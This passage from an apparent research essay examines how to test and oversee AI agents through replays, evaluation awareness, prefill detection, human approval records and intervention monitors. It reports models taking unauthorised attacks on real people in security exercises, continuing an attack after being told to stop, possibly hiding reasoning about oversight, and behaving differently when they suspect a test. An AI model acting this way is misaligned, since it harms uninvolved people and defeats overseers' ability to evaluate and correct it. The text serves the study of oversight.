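In a second case, the agents worked separately. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate is not an estimate for office work. But a professional security tester who attacked uninvolved people would risk prosecution, so an archive of professional testers'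 work would probably contain no comparable case.

A grader can also miss these harms. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's own study of the incident, cites a similar incident inside Anthropic. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Does the agent behave normally in a replay?

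If an agent recognises a replay as a test, harmless behaviour in the replay may not predict how it will behave in real work. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 to read finished conversations and classify each as real use or a test. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They often recognised tests by exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". They labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, which is at most about 14%.

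This is good evidence for replaying chats, but the conditions were favorable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In OpenAI's Codex test, suspicion was far more common in the replays than in the original traffic, perhaps because simulated tools give a model more to notice.

The classification shows what a model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it thinks about while working. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2–26.8% of actual alignment tests. A model may also stop writing such thoughts down. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, reasoning about graders and oversight rose in several tests. In one of them, about falsifying records, it then fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by release, and the misbehavior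 fell too. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped mentioning it.

Newer models are more likely to consider that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic looked for effects on behavior by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

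An agent that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid if real people could be harmed. UK AISI ran into both problems in 100 simulated security exercises. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted an unauthorised attack in 32% of them. Its attack rate on real systems could be lower. Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The two newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are safer or only more alert to being tested.

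An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly weaken a safety claim. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of replays. Only the other 4% show how it behaves at work, so only 52,000 of 1.3 million clean replays would count, and the limit would rise from 2.3 to 58 harms per million. This is a pessimistic case, since most suspicion probably doesn't change behavior. But oversampling could make the problem worse, because tickets that offer an easy chance to do damage are the most likely to look like tests.

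Asking an agent what it would do cannot replace running it. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident from a summary of the work so far and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person who had no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 added, it continued the attack in every run. When they also told it explicitly not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

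### Replaying steps that the agent didn't take

A replay that begins halfway through a ticket gives the agent another clue, because someone else took the earlier steps. Testers often present such steps as the model's own messages, a technique called prefilling. To test whether models notice, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked trivial questions, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept the ones it answered consistently. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to argue for the opposite choice.

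When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When asked more explicitly, it identified up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. In nearly half of the cases with altered reasoning, it returned to its usual preference, often without recognising the insertion. Differences in style mainly affected whether the model noticed an insertion, while conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to them.

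Results on realistic agent work were less consistent. Opus 4.5 did well at telling its own coding runs from other models', but its accuracy on chats was close to chance. Some models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never remarked on a replaced message, so an agent's silence is weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

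None of these experiments used a person's work, which would probably be easier to recognise. An engineer makes typing errors, uses private abbreviations, might leave 40 minutes between two commands and rarely explains them. Converting her commands into the agent's message format could add artefacts like the hidden tags. A tester could have a model rewrite her steps in the agent's style, and Wang and colleagues found that imitating a model's own writing reduced detection. But the rewriting might add reasons that the engineer never had, and the agent might still abandon an approach it wouldn't have chosen. The tester then couldn't tell whether the agent had become suspicious or disagreed with the engineer.

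Telling the agent the truth is simpler: a colleague took these steps, and it should carry on from there. This explains why the earlier steps reflect the engineer's habits, and it is plausible because people do hand over half-finished work. The agent may still suspect a test for other reasons, such as a ticket dated two years ago. The firm can check for this by replaying handovers that the agent has already handled live under supervision. If the agent asks for permission before deleting data in 90% of the replays but only 70% of the live cases, the replays overstate its caution.

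## Can records show when a person should step in?

When an agent asks before it deletes data, its overseer can let it continue, ask a question first, take over the work or stop it. A firm with a year of agent logs may hope to learn from them which choice works best in each situation.

Ordinary logs can't show when a person should step in, for the same reason that the refund log couldn't show how refused refunds would have turned out. If an engineer stops the agent from restarting node 3, nobody finds out whether the restart would have cut off a backup, and if she allows the restart, nobody finds out how the ticket would have gone if she had taken over.

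A successful intervention can also look unnecessary. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses hotline workers who decide whether to send a social worker to a family. If the visit makes the child safer, the file shows a visit and no later harm, just as it would if the child had never been in danger.

### Do past approvals show which actions were safe?

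A firm could use the overseers' judgement in place of the missing outcomes, counting approved actions as safe and rejected ones as dangerous. This works only if people examine what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

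Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that users catch the same share of dangerous requests as the testers did. Among 100,000 requests, users would approve 86 of the 100 dangerous ones and reject the other 14, along with about 2,986 harmless ones. A monitor trained on these records would learn to treat dangerous commands as usually fine and to associate rejections mostly with something other than danger.

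Real users may do better, because the testers had no code of their own to protect. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so an approved plan is probably better evidence than an approved command.

Even a considered approval can be ambiguous. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who judged every action as it came up let through about 40% of these extra actions. Those who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data let through about 60%, mostly by approving the action when the agent asked. Some of them may have missed the overreach, while others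 may have liked the extra help, but the record of approvals looks the same.

The meaning of an approval can also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part, while they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the period. It looks like the reviewers were increasingly approving agents' code out of habit, but the study did not measure the code's quality, so some of the increase may be due to better code.

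Some recorded approvals involve no decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (The Decoder) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so many of them have probably moved from checking each action to watching the work as a whole.

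Interrupting an agent takes more effort than approving its actions, but how often it happens also depends on who is watching. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some hardly ever stepped in, some stepped in constantly, and some took over late and kept control. People stepped in to correct mistakes, but also to state a preference they hadn't mentioned or to get past a difficult menu. Models trained on these records became much better at predicting when a person would step in, and users rated agents that used the predictions as more useful. However, the models predict when people do step in, which may not be when stepping in would produce the best result.

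It would also be risky to treat overseers as correct wherever they nearly always agree, as De-Arteaga and colleagues propose for other expert decisions, because the overseers may all be approving actions without checking them.

Firms can look for decisions that somebody thought about, but these are scarce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 52 real cases in which the company's agent had overstepped, drawn from actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later. The company's automated check missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed.

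### Risk of failure and the value of stepping in

To decide whether to step in, an overseer has to compare two futures. Write h for the situation so far and U for the value of the final result, minus the cost of getting there. The value of an intervention is

V(h) = E[U | h, intervene] − E[U | h, continue].

Many monitoring systems estimate only the risk of failure if the agent continues, P(fail | h, continue), and call a person when that risk gets too high. They don't estimate what would happen if a person stepped in. The three database tickets below show why both estimates are needed.

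| Ticket | Agent fails if it continues | Engineer fails if she takes over | Gain in success from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar fault | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Only copy of the data already lost | 80% | 80% | None |
| Routine fault, half repaired | 20% | 25% | −5 points |

A monitor that measures only the risk of failure treats the first two tickets alike, but the engineer should take over the first and stop work on the second. If she stepped in on the third, she would have to work out what the agent had done, and she might break a repair that was going well.

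Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how much harm such interruptions can do. Their monitor scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. This cut one model's success rate on questions that need several steps of research from 64% to, at best, 38.5%.

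Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks in a text game, one model failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued 12% of its failures and ruined 56% of its successes, a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only half the time would lose 22 points. Both rates include luck, because a second run without any intervention would also rescue some failures and lose some successes, but the luck cancels on average in the net change. A firm can run this kind of pilot before it switches a monitor on, provided that it can run the same tasks twice.

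A high score for predicting failure may not reflect what happened in the run. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models on 500 software bugs. Predicting failure only from how many other models had failed the same bug scored 0.92, while monitors that read the agent's work scored about 0.62. Reading the work did not measurably improve predictions once Shi and Assunção accounted for the bug's difficulty and the model's ability. A hard bug may need a person, a weak model may need a stronger replacement, and an unlucky run may need only another attempt, so an alarm that doesn't distinguish these cases doesn't show the overseer what to do.

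### Trying every option from the same situation

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) obtains the missing outcomes by forking runs in ALFWorld, the same household game. The researchers replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point, checked that each step matched the original, then tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the game's built-in planner, and quitting. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handing over and for each further step.

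They judged each decision rule by its regret, the average amount by which its choices fell short of the best option. If u_a(hᵢ) is the score of option a at point i and π(hᵢ) is the rule's choice, then

regret = (1/N) · Σ [maxₐ u_a(hᵢ) − u_π(hᵢ)(hᵢ)].

Zhang and colleagues then trained several monitors on the same information with the same method, and changed only what each monitor learned to predict.

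| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| Score if the agent continued | 0.451 |
| Score from handing over, minus score from continuing | 0.152 |
| Score from handing over | 0.094 |
| Scores from handing over and from continuing, separately | 0.069 |

Training on the result of a person stepping in, instead of on failure, removed more than four fifths of the regret. Using the difference between the two scores worked slightly worse than using the handover score alone, because the monitor could also quit. A difference of zero might mean that both options would succeed or that both would fail, and quitting makes sense only if both would fail.

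Better calibration didn't reduce regret. A risk score is well calibrated if about 70% of cases with a stated risk of 70% fail, for example. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence score, which cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Recalibrating kept the scores in the same order, so a threshold could only pick out the same groups of cases as before. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of situation were mixed across the whole range.

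The researchers also tested a controller trained on forks. In 300 new tasks, it could call GPT-5.4 to take over. It handed over in 35% of the tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that reacted to the risk of failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every time led to success in only 40%.

On the study's own scale, however, the better controller averaged 0.020, while quitting at the first opportunity would have scored −0.010. That lead was tiny, partly because a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added. Zhang and colleagues also can't tell how much of the better controller's lead over the other controller came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better moments.

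The method may not help as much elsewhere. The agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest gains came from one text game with an expert planner. Regret fell by 0.076 in a second game about science experiments, but by only 0.029 on school mathematics and 0.019 on research questions, and the last figure could easily be chance. In those last two tests, stepping in meant asking the same model to check its answer, a weak form of help. When the planner in the household game took only two or three steps and then stopped, training on the handover score alone no longer beat training on failure. Nobody tested handovers to a person, who would need time to read the history and might be busy.

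### Why importance weighting suits an overseer

Forking requires a copy of the environment. A firm without one can randomise some of the overseer's choices in live work and weight the results. This is much more practical than weighting an agent's whole runs, because the overseer has few options and makes no decision at most steps.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at only three of them a lottery decides, with equal chances, whether to pause the agent or let it go ahead. To estimate what would happen if the agent always went ahead, the tester keeps the runs in which the lottery allowed all three actions and gives each a weight of 2³ = 8. A thousand such tasks are about as informative as 125 runs in which the agent always goes ahead. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, a single run could have a weight of 127,000.

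As with the refund lottery, the tester knows the exact probabilities, and no hidden reason can influence the choice. The log also contains the target agent's own work, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the agent would have carried on as an engineer did. But the estimate becomes outdated when the firm changes the agent.

### An example with 2,000 pauses

For example, a firm's rules might call for pausing an agent 2,000 times a month before low-stakes actions that staff can undo within a day, such as renaming shared files or changing calendar entries. The firm picks 200 of these actions at random and lets them go ahead without a pause, and six cause damage.

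The damage rate among the 200 is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. Each of the 200 represents ten actions, so the firm would expect about 60 cases of damage without any pauses. If pausing prevents all damage, the 1,800 pauses that took place prevented about 54 cases, with an interval of roughly 25 to 115.

But a pause doesn't always prevent damage, because the person may approve a harmful action or the delay may cause other trouble. Suppose that 18 of the 1,800 paused actions (1%) still ended in damage. Pausing then lowered the damage rate by two percentage points, which prevented about 36 cases, with an interval of roughly 5 to 97. If each pause takes two minutes of a person's time, the pauses take 60 hours in total, or 100 minutes for each case prevented. Pausing is worthwhile only if a typical case takes longer than that to fix. Because the interval is so wide, the firm should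 probably run the lottery for a few more months before it decides.

The firm can also use the same data to find a better rule. Suppose that 80 of the 200 released actions touched a folder used by several teams, and that these caused five of the six cases of damage. Pausing only such actions would reduce the number of pauses from 2,000 a month to about 800 and would cover about 50 of the expected 60 cases. The firm should test this rule on next month's lottery, since it chose the rule after seeing which actions had gone wrong.

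Staff must not overrule the lottery and must search equally hard for damage in both groups. The result covers only actions that the current rules would pause. The firm can learn about the rest by pausing a few of them at random, which takes a little time but exposes nobody to extra danger.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A firm must not run this lottery on irreversible actions, such as sending a large payment, deleting the only copy of a record or emailing medical details to a stranger. If one such action in 200 would destroy a customer database, releasing 200 would destroy one database on average, and the customers would suffer much of the harm from an experiment they hadn't agreed to. The firm might also learn little, because even if all 200 went well, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as 1.5%.

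Simulation can supply part of the answer. When an overseer stops a deletion, the firm can save the state of the system, carry out the deletion on a disconnected copy and check which records disappear. Developers of self-driving cars similarly simulate whether a car would have hit anything if the safety driver had not taken the wheel. A copy of a database can show what a deletion would have destroyed, but not whether a bank would have recovered a mistaken payment or how a patient would have reacted to the email. The firm would have to rely on a simulated prediction for those outcomes, and simulators are least reliable on destructive actions that nobody has logged. A simulated result that looks harmless is therefore a poor reason to remove a pause.

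The firm also needs to know whether its overseers would catch a dangerous request. It can test this safely as Anthropic's experiment did, by changing only the text of the request and never running the dangerous command. Suppose tests on a copy show that 40 of 100 paused deletions would have destroyed records somebody needed, and staff reject 30% of planted requests of this kind. Asking for approval would then prevent about 12 of the 40 losses. Blocking all 100 would prevent all 40, but a person would have to do the 60 harmless deletions by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A firm that follows this advice should plant test requests among the real ones to check that its reviewers are still reading them.
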